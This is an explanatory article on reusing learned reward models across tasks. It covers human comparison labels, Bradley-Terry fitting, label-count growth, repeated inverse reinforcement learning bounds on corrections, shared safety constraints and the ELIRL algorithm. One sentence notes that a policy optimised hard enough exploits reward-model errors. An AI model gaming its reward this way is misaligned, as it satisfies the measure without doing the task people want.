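# Reusing Learned Reward Models Across Tasks: Meta-Learning, Shared Preference Priors and the Growth of Human Feedback

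## How rewards are learned from human comparisons, and how the labels are counted

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It receives a number, the reward, after each action, and training adjusts it to increase its total reward over time. For many tasks, nobody can write a formula that produces sensible rewards. Researchers instead ask people to judge samples of the agent's behaviour, train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements, and use its output as the reward. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. It has been used to train language models since InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, and robotics groups use it to teach movements that are easy to recognise but hard to specify.

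Human judgements are the expensive part of learning a reward. Labels that people gave on summaries are of little use for training a robot to open a drawer, so a new skill normally requires a new batch of labels. A lifelong agent, which meets tasks one after another and keeps what it learned from earlier ones, would therefore need new labels indefinitely. Several lines of research try to reuse what was learned from earlier labels. Some assume a preference common to all tasks, some recombine a small set of learned rewards, some train an initial model that can adapt to a new task with a few labels, and some train one general reward model on a very large collection of comparisons. Any of these may reduce the number of labels the next skill needs, but whether the total then grows more slowly than the number of skills is a separate question that takes some definitions and a little arithmetic to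 settle.

### Policies, rewards and reward models

An agent's policy gives the probability of each possible action in every situation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), applies this to language models by treating the prompt as the situation and the whole response as the action. A reward function assigns a number to each combination of situation and action, and the agent aims for a policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, usually with later rewards counting slightly less. A task is an environment with its own reward function, and a skill is a task the agent has learned to do well.

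Hand-written reward functions often go wrong, even when experts write them. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) trained small drones to fly loops and figures of eight. They found that hand-crafted rewards for such manoeuvres matched human judgement about which of two flights looked better only 60.7% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

Comparisons are the usual way to collect such judgements. Liu and colleagues note that saying which of two answers is better is much easier than writing an ideal answer. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) chose comparisons for their robots because numerical scores and long rankings, though they carry more information, are harder for people to give. The reward model trained on these comparisons is typically a neural network that outputs a single number. For text,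 engineers often take a pretrained language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a score.

### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

The standard link between scores and human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two behaviours, the model puts the probability that a person prefers A at

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

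For robots, A and B are short clips, and *r*(A) is the sum of the rewards at every time step of the clip. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded human choices as likely as possible, which is the same as minimising the loss

$$L = -\sum_{\text{comparisons}} \log \sigma\big(r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{rejected})\big).$$

If an untrained reward model gives clip A of a driving agent a total of 2 and clip B a total of 1, the difference of 1 gives a predicted probability of σ(1), about 0.73, that a person prefers A. If the person does choose A, this comparison adds 0.31 to the loss. If the person chooses B, perhaps because the car in clip A touched the grass, it adds 1.31, and the correction is larger too. Moving each score directly by one gradient step of size 1 then lowers A from 2 to 1.27 and raises B from 1 to 1.73, after which the model predicts a 61% chance that a person prefers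 B. In a real network, the same parameters produce the scores of every clip, so the update is also likely to lower the scores of all other clips with grass in them. This generalization lets a reward model score clips that nobody has compared, and every scheme for reusing labels across tasks depends on it.

The formula uses only the difference between the two clips' scores. Adding 100 to both scores doesn't change the result, so comparisons can't determine where zero lies. A score of 5 from a reward model for parking is therefore not comparable to a score of 5 from a separately trained model for overtaking, which matters when adding the two together.

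A label can also reflect the reason for a choice. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) asked users of a car-racing game to explain each preference. In a typical setting, an ordinary preference for the first clip becomes a target probability of 0.75, a preference based on safety becomes 1, and a tie becomes 0.5. When the reward model predicts 0.5, the safety label raises that prediction twice as strongly as the ordinary one.

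Once the reward model is trained, reinforcement learning improves the policy against it. For language models, the objective normally includes a penalty for drifting far from the starting policy, because a policy optimized hard enough will exploit the reward model's errors. In robotics, reward learning and policy training often alternate. People label some clips, the policy trains for a while, and people then label clips of the new behaviour. A single skill can require many labels. Hejna and Sadigh report that PEBBLE, a well-known single-task method, needed 25,000 comparisons to learn to open a drawer.

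### Rewards from demonstrations

People can also show what they want through demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour is the best available, but infinitely many reward functions usually meet this condition. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the ambiguity to three causes. First, a reward that is the same everywhere makes all behaviour optimal, including the demonstrated behaviour. Second, changing a reward's units or adding a constant to it does not change which behaviour is best, so rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 on four states lead to the same choices as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Third, a demonstration covers only the choices available in one environment.

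That last cause is the one that hurts reuse. A courier who always takes the left-hand road may like that road or may dislike the toll on the other one, and her route can't show which until someone abolishes the toll. This ambiguity may be harmless for a single fixed task. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that there is often no need to find the unique true reward if every plausible candidate leads to the same outcome. But candidates that lead to the same outcome in one task can lead to different outcomes in a new one. Comparisons have the same weakness, because they too cover only the behaviours that people saw.

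### What counts towards the total

Write *F*(*T*) for all the human labels spent by the time an agent has learned *T* tasks. It has four parts:

$$F(T) = S + \sum_{t=1}^{T} (a_t + c_t) + R(T).$$

*S* is the number of labels people give once to train whatever the tasks have in common. For each task *t*, *a*ₜ is the number of labels used to adapt the reused reward model, and *c*ₜ is the number of human checks of the finished behaviour. *R*(*T*) is the amount of later relabelling, needed when old labels no longer suit what the agent does. A household robot might start from 10,000 comparisons and then need 15 adaptation labels and 5 checks for each new chore. With no relabelling, the total for *T* chores is 10,000 + 20*T* labels and checks.

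Growth is sublinear if *F*(*T*)/*T*, the average number of labels per task, tends to zero. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, use the same condition for an agent that can consult a human mentor. They call the agent self-sufficient when its rate of queries goes to zero, and they prove that this is possible, with good performance, if knowledge carries over between similar situations. Their *T* counts time steps rather than tasks, so an agent can meet their condition without needing fewer queries per task. Suppose each new task needs 20 queries and the *t*-th task lasts *t* steps. After 1,000 tasks the agent has made 20,000 queries in 500,500 steps, a rate of about 4% that keeps falling towards zero even though the number of queries per task stays at 20.

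The table compares three growth patterns with the ordinary practice of collecting 1,000 new labels for every task. The numbers are invented, and the average per task is in brackets.

| Pattern | *T* = 10 | *T* = 100 | *T* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh labels every time: 1,000*T* | 10,000 (1,000) | 100,000 (1,000) | 1,000,000 (1,000) |
| Levels off: 10,000*T*/(*T* + 10) | 5,000 (500) | 9,091 (91) | 9,901 (9.9) |
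| Square root: 1,000√*T* | 3,162 (316) | 10,000 (100) | 31,623 (32) |
| Linear, small slope: 10,000 + 20*T* | 10,200 (1,020) | 12,000 (120) | 30,000 (30) |

The household robot's label total, in the bottom row, grows linearly with the number of tasks. Its average still falls from 1,020 labels per task to 30, a steeper drop than in the square-root row, and at 1,000 tasks its total is the lower of the two. The average falls only because the 10,000 shared labels are spread over more tasks. It can never fall below 20, the number of labels each new task needs however many came before, and any floor above zero makes the total grow linearly. At a million tasks the robot has used just over 20 million labels, compared with one million in the square-root row and about 10,000 in the row that levels off.

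The number of labels the next task needs is a better measure. For the robot it is always 20. In the square-root row, the 101st task still needs about 50 labels and the 1,001st about 16, so the pattern that eventually needs fewer labels needs more at a hundred tasks. An experiment with ten or fifty tasks could easily rank the two patterns in the wrong order. Telling them apart requires either a long run of tasks or an argument for why the number of labels each new task needs should keep falling.

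Theory gives some reason to expect a floor on the number of examples each task needs. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011) considers a learner that faces many related tasks and must find the features they share. For neural-network features, the number of examples that suffices for each of *n* tasks scales as *a* + *b*/*n*, where *b* reflects the difficulty of finding the features and *a* is what a task would need if the right features were already known. The total across all *n* tasks is then *an* + *b*, which is the household robot's formula with *a* = 20 and *b* = 10,000.

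Cao, Liu and Vempala (2021), in *Provable Lifelong Learning of Representations*, prove a bound of the same form for tasks that arrive one at a time. Their tasks are classification problems on inputs with *d* dimensions, and every correct classifier is a combination of the same *k* hidden features. The algorithm tries to solve each new task with the features it already has and learns a new feature only when the error is too high. Up to constants and logarithms, *m* tasks at error rate ε need *dk*^1.5/ε examples for the features and another *km*/ε for the tasks themselves. With 1,000 dimensions, four features and an error of 10%, that is 80,000 shared examples plus 40 per task. A thousand tasks then take 120,000 examples, compared with roughly ten million if each is learned from scratch. The total still grows linearly with the number of tasks. The paper also proves a matching lower bound, but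 only for learners that use a single-task learner as a black box, and the number of tasks in the hard case is exponential in *k*. *Bridging Lifelong and Multi-Task Representation Learning via Algorithm and Complexity Measure* (2025) arrives at a bound of the same form, with a fixed number of examples plus more for testing old features on every task.

These results concern ordinary labelled examples, and an agent's preferences might have more structure than the theorems assume. But they show what a claim of sublinear growth has to overcome. Because labels come in whole numbers, the average per task can fall to zero only if the share of tasks that receive any human label also falls to zero. If every new task needs even one label, the total grows at least linearly with the number of tasks.

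### Costs that the count often leaves out

Published label counts are hard to compare, partly because some labels take much more effort than others. The reward-model project *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that annotating one pair of texts took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators needed 419 seconds for a plain choice between two long answers to deliberately hard questions. Labeling time can also rise as tasks get harder. In a small study of simulated traffic, *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models Using Implicit Feedback* (2025) found that the average time to rank scenes rose from 0.7 seconds with one road user to 42.1 seconds with eighty. In the square-root row above, going from 100 to 1,000 tasks takes about 21,600 labels. That is about four hours of work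 at 0.7 seconds per label and over 250 hours at 42.1 seconds, so the hours of work might not grow slowly even if the number of labels does.

Simulated labels are a bigger gap in the record. Much robotics research uses no human labels and instead computes each comparison from a known reward function, choosing the clip with the higher total reward. Hejna and Sadigh generated their pretraining comparisons this way, and the main experiments of *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) still use only simulated comparisons. Simulation is a fair way to test an algorithm, but where no reward function exists, people have to supply those labels by hand, and the labels belong in *S*. Simulation also hides how differently people can answer. On two datasets in which a simulated robot hand manipulates a pen, *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026)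 found that human labels contradicted the official reward in 60% and 55% of comparisons. The paper treats this as noise, but random guessing would give about 50%, so the annotators may have been judging something else. People also give attention to pairs that yield no label. Hejna and Sadigh had to add a "skip" option because the pairs their algorithm ranked as most informative often looked identical to people.

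Labels from a language model are a further case, because the judge applies no known reward. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of a human preference label at about 1.30 dollars and that of a fully synthetic example, conversation included, at one to two cents. A hundred dollars therefore buys 76 human examples or nearly 10,000 synthetic ones for training a helpful assistant. Synthetic data gave better results at every matched budget, but most of its benefit came within the first few hundred dollars. Human data kept improving results, and at 13,000 dollars it overtook the best synthetic result on helpfulness for two of the three models tested, though for none of them on summarisation. A method that swaps one source for the other changes the kind of data it uses, so *F*(*T*) should count only human labels, with synthetic ones in a separate column.

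Label counts usually leave out demonstrations and written instructions. Before users compared any clips in the study by Kazantzidis and colleagues, someone had to provide recordings of earlier driving, and a user then played for a few minutes in a simulator learned from those recordings. The researchers also decided in advance that hitting a car matters at least as much as hitting a pothole, and a pothole at least as much as driving on grass. That ordering is an important human preference, but it adds nothing to the number of comparisons. The same is true of the instructions that an annotator or a language-model judge follows. A page of instructions may save thousands of labels, but if every new task needs a new page, the human work still grows with the number of tasks.

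Checking is the easiest human work to overlook. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017), an agent proposes a policy for each new task, and a person gives a demonstration only if the policy is clearly worse than what the person would have done. The number of such mistakes is provably limited, but the person still has to examine every proposal. That adds one judgement per task, so the total grows linearly with the number of tasks. Amin and colleagues defend this by arguing that the agent needs only a yes or no, and they note that supervision can end once the agent has identified the person's reward function. Until then, the total can grow more slowly than the number of tasks only if checks become less frequent. A person who checked only tasks 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on would make 31 checks in the first thousand tasks, and the other 969 policies would go into use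 unchecked.

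## One hidden preference behind every task: a fixed limit on corrections

Someone who asks a household robot for coffee in the morning and clean dishes at night expects it not to break plates during either task. If the robot could learn such standing wishes once, later tasks would need no labels about them. Amin and colleagues built their theory of repeated inverse reinforcement learning on this idea. They prove that there is a limit on how many times a person has to correct the agent, and that this limit does not depend on the number of tasks.

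In their setting the reward for task *t* is a sum:

$$Y_t = \theta + R_t.$$

The agent knows *R*ₜ, the goal of the task. It never observes θ, the human's preference, which stays the same in every task. In the paper's driving example, *R*ₜ rewards a completed parallel park, while θ covers courtesy towards pedestrians and other drivers, which is much harder to write down. An agent that maximised *R*ₜ alone might complete the park but box in the cars on either side.

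Tasks can arrive in any order, including the worst possible one, and they may differ in layout and in what each action does. The agent proposes a policy for each task. If the policy's value under θ + *R* falls short of the best achievable by more than a tolerance ε, the human demonstrates the best policy, which counts as one correction.

### How a correction rules out candidates

Suppose the only unknown is how much the person cares about leaving room for the car next door. The true value is 0.6, but the agent knows only that it lies between −1 and 1, so it acts on the midpoint, 0. In today's task, leaving room lowers the task reward by 0.2, so the agent blocks the neighbour. This choice is 0.4 worse than the person's own, which exceeds the tolerance of 0.1, so the person corrects the agent by showing it the other parking spot. The agent concludes that the value is above 0 and moves to the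 new midpoint, 0.5.

Next time, leaving room lowers the reward by 0.3, and the agent correctly leaves room. When leaving room lowers it by 0.55, the agent blocks the neighbour again, but this is only 0.05 worse and the person doesn't correct it. No later parking task can lead to a correction. The agent never learns the exact value, but it doesn't need to, because it now goes wrong only when leaving room lowers the reward by between 0.5 and 0.6, and then it loses at most 0.1.

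With more unknowns, θ becomes a list of *d* numbers between −1 and 1, one for each feature that the person might care about. A policy also becomes a list of *d* numbers, *x*, which records how much of each feature it produces over time, and its value is the weighted sum (θ + *R*)·*x*. In place of an interval, the agent keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball in *d* dimensions that contains every θ still in play. The algorithm runs as follows:

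1. Start with a ball large enough to hold all possible values of θ. Its radius is √*d*.
2. Treat the centre *c* of the ellipsoid as if it were θ, and propose the policy that is best under *c* + *R*.
3. If the person approves, change nothing.
4. If the person corrects the policy, subtract the proposed policy's feature list from the demonstrated one to get a direction *v*. The demonstrated policy is better under the true reward, so (θ + *R*)·*v* > ε. It was no better under the agent's guess, so (*c* + *R*)·*v* ≤ 0. Subtracting the second from the first removes *R* and leaves (θ − *c*)·*v* > ε. The true θ therefore lies on one side of a plane through the centre, and the agent discards the other half.
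5. Draw the smallest ellipsoid around the remaining half and go on to the next task.

The new ellipsoid takes back some of the discarded region, so a correction does not halve the volume. It does multiply it by at most *e*^(−1/(2(*d*+1))), a cut of at least 4.4% when *d* is 10. This shrinking has to stop somewhere. Because every correction involves a gap of more than ε, no cut can remove a candidate that is within ε/2 of the true θ on every feature, and a ball of radius ε/4 always survives. Dividing the total possible shrinkage by the shrinkage per correction gives the limit:

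$$\text{corrections} \le 2d(d+1)\,\ln\frac{4\sqrt{d}}{\varepsilon}.$$

### How many corrections that allows

For ten features and a tolerance of 0.1, the limit is 220 × 4.84, or about 1,065 corrections, no matter how many tasks follow. The number of features matters far more than the tolerance. Twenty features raise the limit to about 4,360, while a tolerance of 0.01 raises it only to 1,571. If the agent has no features and must learn a separate value for each of 1,000 states, the limit is about 14 million.

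No algorithm can avoid corrections altogether. Amin and colleagues construct a sequence of tasks that test one feature at a time, with *R* chosen so that the agent can only guess which option the person prefers. Each pass through the features roughly halves the uncertainty, so the number of mistakes is at least of order *d* log(1/ε). With the constants from their proof, this lower bound is only about 5 corrections in the ten-feature example, far below 1,065.

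In newer algorithms, the limit on corrections grows more slowly with the number of features, *d*. Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization*, describe a medical resident who recommends a treatment for each patient and then sees what the attending physician chose. *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms* (2021) had reduced this problem to cutting away candidates with planes, much as the ellipsoid method does. The best earlier efficient algorithm limited the resident's total shortfall to an amount proportional to *d*, and only a much slower, randomised algorithm had reached √*d*. Gupta and colleagues' efficient algorithm keeps the shortfall below 13√*d* for any number of patients, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. Rescaled to the units of Amin and colleagues, this allows at most 12.75*d*/ε corrections.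 With ε = 0.1, the limit is 1,275 corrections for ten features, slightly worse than the ellipsoid bound, but for a hundred features it is 12,750, compared with about 121,000 for the ellipsoid method.

When the options are discrete, the tolerance can be dropped as well. *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (Kitaoka, 2026) studies choices described by whole numbers, with a single best answer each time. Some set of weights then separates the best answer from every wrong one by a minimum margin, and Kitaoka proves that the total number of mistakes is finite, even when the smallest ones are counted. In both 2026 papers, the learner sees the expert's choice every time, so the human input still grows with the number of tasks.

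An agent that can choose its own tasks needs far fewer demonstrations. Amin and colleagues describe an artificial environment in which every state offers two actions, one that stays in that state and one that leads to a reference state worth zero. By adjusting *R*, the agent can test at every state whether θ is above or below a chosen number, and a single demonstration gives the results for all states. Repeating this as a binary search finds every value to within ε in on the order of log(1/ε) demonstrations, regardless of the number of states. Four are enough to find every value to within 0.1. With 1,000 states, however, those four demonstrations contain 3,996 separate decisions. A household robot also can't redesign the house to create the tasks it needs.

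The limit of 1,065 also assumes that the person hands over a complete policy. In the more realistic version, the agent acts once, and the person looks for an action that is worse than the best one by more than ε. The person then demonstrates from that state, because a new run from the start might never reach it. A single run also depends partly on chance, so the algorithm averages a batch of corrections before it makes a cut. The limit rises to order *d*²/ε², up to logarithmic factors. Tightening the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies this limit by at least a hundred, whereas it raises the complete-policy limit by about half.

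### Checks keep growing

Corrections level off, but the human also examines every proposal. In the ten-feature example, the totals are:

| Tasks | Corrections, at most | Checks | Total, at most | Average per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 1,065 | 10,000 | 11,065 | 1.11 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,065 | 1,000,000 | 1,001,065 | 1.001 |

The theorem guarantees nothing about the first thousand tasks, since the agent could be wrong on every one. After that, the average number of corrections per task falls towards zero, and the average human feedback needed per task approaches its minimum of one check.

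Amin and colleagues point out that a check takes only a yes or a no, and they say that a shortfall the human doesn't notice arguably shouldn't count as a mistake. The second point is reasonable when the aim is to satisfy the person. It is less convincing for the safety and moral concerns that θ is supposed to capture, because people can overlook a danger in a plan that looks fine. The yes or no is also not always easy to give, since the person has to know how good the best policy would have been.

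Supervision can end once the agent has identified θ, but it is hard to know when that has happened. The algorithm does not update on approvals, so the ellipsoid is the same size after 10,000 approvals in a row. A long run without corrections may only mean that the tasks were alike. Amin and colleagues prove that θ is identifiable if the agent can set *R* freely in a fixed environment whose policies differ enough in every feature. This takes on the order of *d*² log(*d*/ε) tasks. After such a practice period, the agent could work unchecked and *F*(*T*) would stop growing, provided θ never changes.

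In practice, the need for constant checking has discouraged researchers from using this approach. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs*, Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues (2019) extended the ellipsoid method to preferences that depend on the situation in a fixed way. In their driving simulation, an ambulance puts speed first and may leave the road, while a bus puts safety first. The hidden preference is a single table that converts *d* facts about the situation into weights on *k* features, and the limit on mistakes grows roughly as *d*²*k*². Every method they tried eventually drove as well as the expert, but the ellipsoid method needed more demonstrations than methods that could reuse all the earlier demonstrations. Belogolovsky and colleagues left it out of their next experiments, on treating sepsis, partly because it "demands constant expert monitoring" while hospitals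 already have many recorded treatments.

### Learning shared constraints from recorded demonstrations

Recorded demonstrations require no checking while the agent learns. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) posed the problem of recovering a constraint that holds in every task, such as that a self-driving car must avoid the scene of an accident. If an expert passes up a route that would have earned more task reward, that route probably violates a constraint.

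Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, turned this into a method that works with neural networks. As in the theory of Amin and colleagues, the task rewards are known and the shared part is hidden, but the agent never queries the expert. Training alternates between using reinforcement learning to find the policy that earns the most reward on each task under the current constraint, and updating the constraint to penalise whatever those policies do that the experts don't. With a single task, the learned constraint tends to forbid everything the expert happened not to do. Experts on different tasks visit different places, so their combined demonstrations show that more of the world is safe.

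Kim and colleagues tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could walk through the walls but was penalized for doing so. A network trained on one task learned imaginary walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Training ten separate networks and combining their outputs also failed. A single network trained on all ten tasks roughly recovered the maze, and its policies matched the experts in reward and safety.

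The learner had demonstrations for all ten tasks, so the case for safety on new tasks rests on the paper's theorems. One gives strict conditions for recovering the constraint exactly. The number of distinct expert policies must equal the number of state-action pairs, which means 400 experts for a ten-by-ten grid with four moves, and each expert must be at the constraint's limit. Another theorem requires only enough tasks drawn at random from the same source as future tasks. That number is fixed in advance, so the total human input could stay constant no matter how many tasks follow. However, this theorem guarantees only average safety across tasks, whereas Amin and colleagues limit the number of bad outcomes even when an adversary picks the tasks.

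A constraint can't express a mild dislike, such as a wish not to waste electricity. Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024), in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, therefore learn a shared reward that they add to a known task reward. They gave experts on a simulated robot arm a hidden preference for moving at a speed of about 0.8. After training on 60,000 demonstrations of one task, the agent moved at the right speed, but a new agent trained on the learned reward did not, even on the same task. The learned reward had a correlation of only 0.18 with the true one.

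More variety within one task helped only on that task. When the demonstrations covered five target positions, new agents reached 82% to 93% of the desired speed on new targets, but only 20% to 50% on other tasks. An agent with no shared reward reached about 40%. Training on six tasks with five targets each produced a reward that transferred to new tasks. On a task outside the training set, a new agent moved at a speed of 0.69, compared with 0.81 for the expert and 0.32 without the shared reward, and completed the task 98.9% of the time. The shared reward's correlation with the true reward rose to 0.88.

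The new task needed no demonstrations, so it used no adaptation labels. The shared part took 10,000 demonstrations for each of the 30 combinations of task and target, or 300,000 in all. Simulated experts trained on the true reward supplied them. For a preference with no formula, people would have to record the demonstrations by hand, and the preference tested here was about as simple as a preference can be.

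### When the assumptions fail

All of this work assumes that the agent knows the task reward, so someone has to write *R* for every new task. Glazer and colleagues consider this fairly easy, since a vision model can check whether a floor is clean. Their experiments also show how much depends on it. A comparison method that had to learn the whole reward moved at only 0.11 and completed the task 67.5% of the time, even though it received demonstrations of the test task. (Rewards whose task part is also unknown need the recombined components of the next section.)

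An error in *R* can also corrupt what the agent learns about θ. After its first correction, the parking agent believes that the value of leaving room lies between 0 and 1. One day the person has heavy shopping and wants to stop by the door, which *R* doesn't account for. The agent leaves room for the neighbour, the person corrects it, and the agent concludes that the value is below 0.5. The true value, 0.6, is now outside the interval, and the algorithm cannot recover it.

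The proof also requires that every task use the same features and that the reward be a weighted sum of them. Belogolovsky and colleagues note that the ellipsoid method doesn't extend to deep networks, so its guarantee doesn't cover reward models that learn their own features from comparisons.

A poor choice of features can also make a learned constraint depend on the vehicle that gave the demonstrations. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) point out that a careful driver avoids both trees and every position from which a crash is inevitable. A learner can't tell the two apart from demonstrations, so it includes both in the constraint, and the constraint's size depends on how fast the vehicle can turn and stop. Qadri and colleagues tested an agile and a sluggish simulated car on about 200 pairs of start and goal positions around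 a circular obstacle. The sluggish car's demonstrations produced a larger forbidden zone. An agile robot that inherits this zone will avoid places it could cross safely. Transfer from a very agile car to a slower one does little harm, because the agile car's zone is barely larger than the obstacle itself. Features that don't depend on the vehicle might solve the problem, but someone would first have to identify them.

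Finally, the same person, with the same θ, must judge every task. Belogolovsky and colleagues relax this slightly by letting the expert's weights vary between corrections, as long as each stays within (1 − γ)ε/(8*k*) of the true value. Here *k* is the number of features, ε is the tolerance, and γ is the discount, which multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay. With three features, a discount of 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.1, the permitted variation is about 0.0004 on a scale from −1 to 1. Two people who share a kitchen will usually differ by more than that, and one person's preferences may change by more than that over the years.

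## Shared reward components with new weights for each task

When the goal of a task is also unknown, the agent has to learn the whole reward. Labels from earlier tasks can still help if different rewards are made of the same parts. For example, a robot that has learned to load a dishwasher has learned part of the reward for setting a table, because it shouldn't drop the dishes in either task. Mendez, Shivkumar and Eaton (2018), in *Lifelong Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed learning such parts from all tasks together, so that for each new task the agent only has to learn how much each part counts.

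Their algorithm is called ELIRL, for Efficient Lifelong Inverse Reinforcement Learning. It describes every situation by *d* numbers, the features, and takes the reward to be a weighted sum of them. The list of feature weights for task *t* is

$$\theta^{(t)} = L\,s^{(t)}.$$

*L* is a table with *d* rows and *k* columns that all tasks share. Each column is a reward component, which is itself a complete reward function. The short list *s*⁽ᵗ⁾ gives the weight of each component in task *t*, and most of its entries are zero. In one of the paper's test environments, 217 features describe a position, but only five colours of object affect the reward. An agent with one component per colour would learn five numbers for each task instead of 217. Later work uses the same factorisation for people, with one short list per person.

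A NIPS reviewer of *Lifelong Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) asked what happens when dropping an object is bad in one task, such as carrying a tray, and right in another, such as throwing something in the bin. Because the entries of *s* can be negative, a component for dropped objects can lower the reward in the first task and raise it in the second. If a single task involves both, however, the features have to distinguish the tray from the bin, because the component weights can't.

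### What happens when a new task arrives

ELIRL learns from demonstrations, and its tasks arrive one at a time in an unknown order. It handles each one as follows:

1. Estimate the reward from this task's demonstrations alone, using a standard method called maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. This assumes that people are exponentially more likely to choose paths with higher total reward. It adjusts the feature weights until the agent's policy would encounter each feature as often as the person did. Call the result α.
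2. Compute a matrix *H* that records how quickly the fit to the demonstrations worsens as the weights move away from α.
3. Keep *L* fixed and choose the *s* that minimises (α − *Ls*)ᵀ*H*(α − *Ls*) + μ‖*s*‖₁. The matrix *H* makes departures from α costly where the demonstrations are clear. The penalty μ‖*s*‖₁, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute component weights, pushes small ones to zero.
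4. Keep *s* fixed and adjust *L* to fit the α of every task so far.

Suppose earlier chores produced a single component, with −2 for a broken plate and −1 for a spill. The demonstrations of a new chore alone suggest −3 and −2. But the person hardly handled any liquid, so *H* gives the plate estimate ten times as much weight as the spill estimate. Leaving out the penalty, the best component weight is 1.51, and the new reward is −3.02 for a plate and −1.51 for a spill. The plate estimate barely changes because it has more evidence behind it, so most of the adjustment is in the spill estimate, which moves towards the value learned from earlier chores.

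Later tasks can improve earlier rewards in the same way. For example, if several chores with a lot of liquid change the component to −2 and −1.5, refitting the earlier chore's component weight gives 1.49. Its spill penalty then changes from −1.51 to −2.24, although nobody has demonstrated that chore again. The refit needs only the stored α and *H*. Without the refit, the old *s* is used with the new *L*, which usually improves the old reward but can occasionally make it worse.

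*A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists ELIRL among the methods that transfer knowledge through rewards, and identifies the main bottleneck of these methods as the effort of keeping rewards aligned with a changing stream of tasks. If people had to do that work, it would count towards *R*(*T*), the later relabelling. ELIRL's refit adds nothing to *R*(*T*) as long as the old demonstrations still show what the person wants.

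### Better rewards from the same number of demonstrations

Mendez and colleagues tested ELIRL in two simulated environments with 100 tasks each. Objectworld is a 32-by-32 grid with coloured objects in random cells. Each task assigns random rewards between −10 and 5 to two to four of the five outer colours, and each reward applies to the 5-by-5 block of cells around any object of that colour. The objects also have inner colours as a distraction. Highway is a three-lane road on which each simulated driver prefers a particular lane and speed, with varying strength.

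The researchers trained *L* on 10 to 100 tasks, then measured performance on all 100 in new random layouts, averaging over 20 task orders. Once *L* had been trained on enough tasks, ELIRL recovered the true rewards more accurately than maximum entropy learning on each task alone, and policies trained on its rewards performed better. With refitted weights, it also outperformed a stronger single-task method, which took 1,008 seconds per Objectworld task compared with 17 for ELIRL. The columns of *L* specialised, though imperfectly, with one responding to orange objects, another to green and yellow, and a third to green, blue and yellow.

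Another experiment used 40 versions of Objectworld with different grid sizes and numbers of colours, so their features no longer matched. For each version, an extended ELIRL also learned a table that translates the shared components into that version's features. Sharing across versions gave more accurate rewards than sharing only within each one. The guarantees for a single hidden preference require the same features in every task, so this extension is more flexible, but it has to learn another table for every new environment.

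The number of demonstrations per task stayed the same from the first task to the hundredth, at 32 for Objectworld and 256 for Highway, for totals of 3,200 and 25,600. Better accuracy from the same number suggests that later tasks could have used fewer, but Mendez and colleagues did not measure how many fewer. The smallest number they tried was five per task, in an additional comparison on 30 Objectworld tasks with 8-by-8 grids. ELIRL learned more accurate rewards there than an earlier multi-task method that received all 30 tasks at once.

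The demonstrations also came from policies computed from the true rewards. One of the NIPS reviewers doubted that the method would work in practice if real people had to give 32 or 256 demonstrations for each of dozens of tasks. Another asked how to choose *k*, which Mendez and colleagues had set from their knowledge of the two environments. The algorithm cannot produce a reward for a new task without demonstrations, because its first step estimates α from that task's own demonstrations before using *L*.

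### A theorem about tasks that arrive one at a time

Wang, Zhang and Vinayak, in *Bridging Lifelong and Multi-Task Representation Learning via Algorithm and Complexity Measure*, prove how many labelled examples are enough for a learner of this general kind. Like the algorithm of Cao and colleagues, their learner first checks whether its existing features are good enough for a new task by fitting only that task's weights to a small sample. If the error is too high, it draws a much larger sample, stores it with the samples from earlier tasks that failed the check, and retrains the shared features on all of them.

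The number of failures is limited because every failing task must provide information about the shared features that the stored tasks didn't. Suppose rewards have three components and the early tasks use only two. The learned features cover those two, so every later task that combines them passes the check. A task that depends on the third component fails, and retraining then adds that component. Tasks that depend only weakly on a component complicate this, but for *k* components and a permitted excess error of ε, the number of failures is still at most of order *k* log(1/ε), even if an adversary chooses the tasks.

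Retraining has to keep the sum of the errors on all stored tasks below ε. Wang and colleagues show that if it only had to keep the error on each stored task below ε, an endless sequence of tasks could each count as new.

For rewards with *d* features and *k* components, the number of examples that suffices for *T* tasks is, up to constants and logarithms,

$$\frac{kT + dk^3}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

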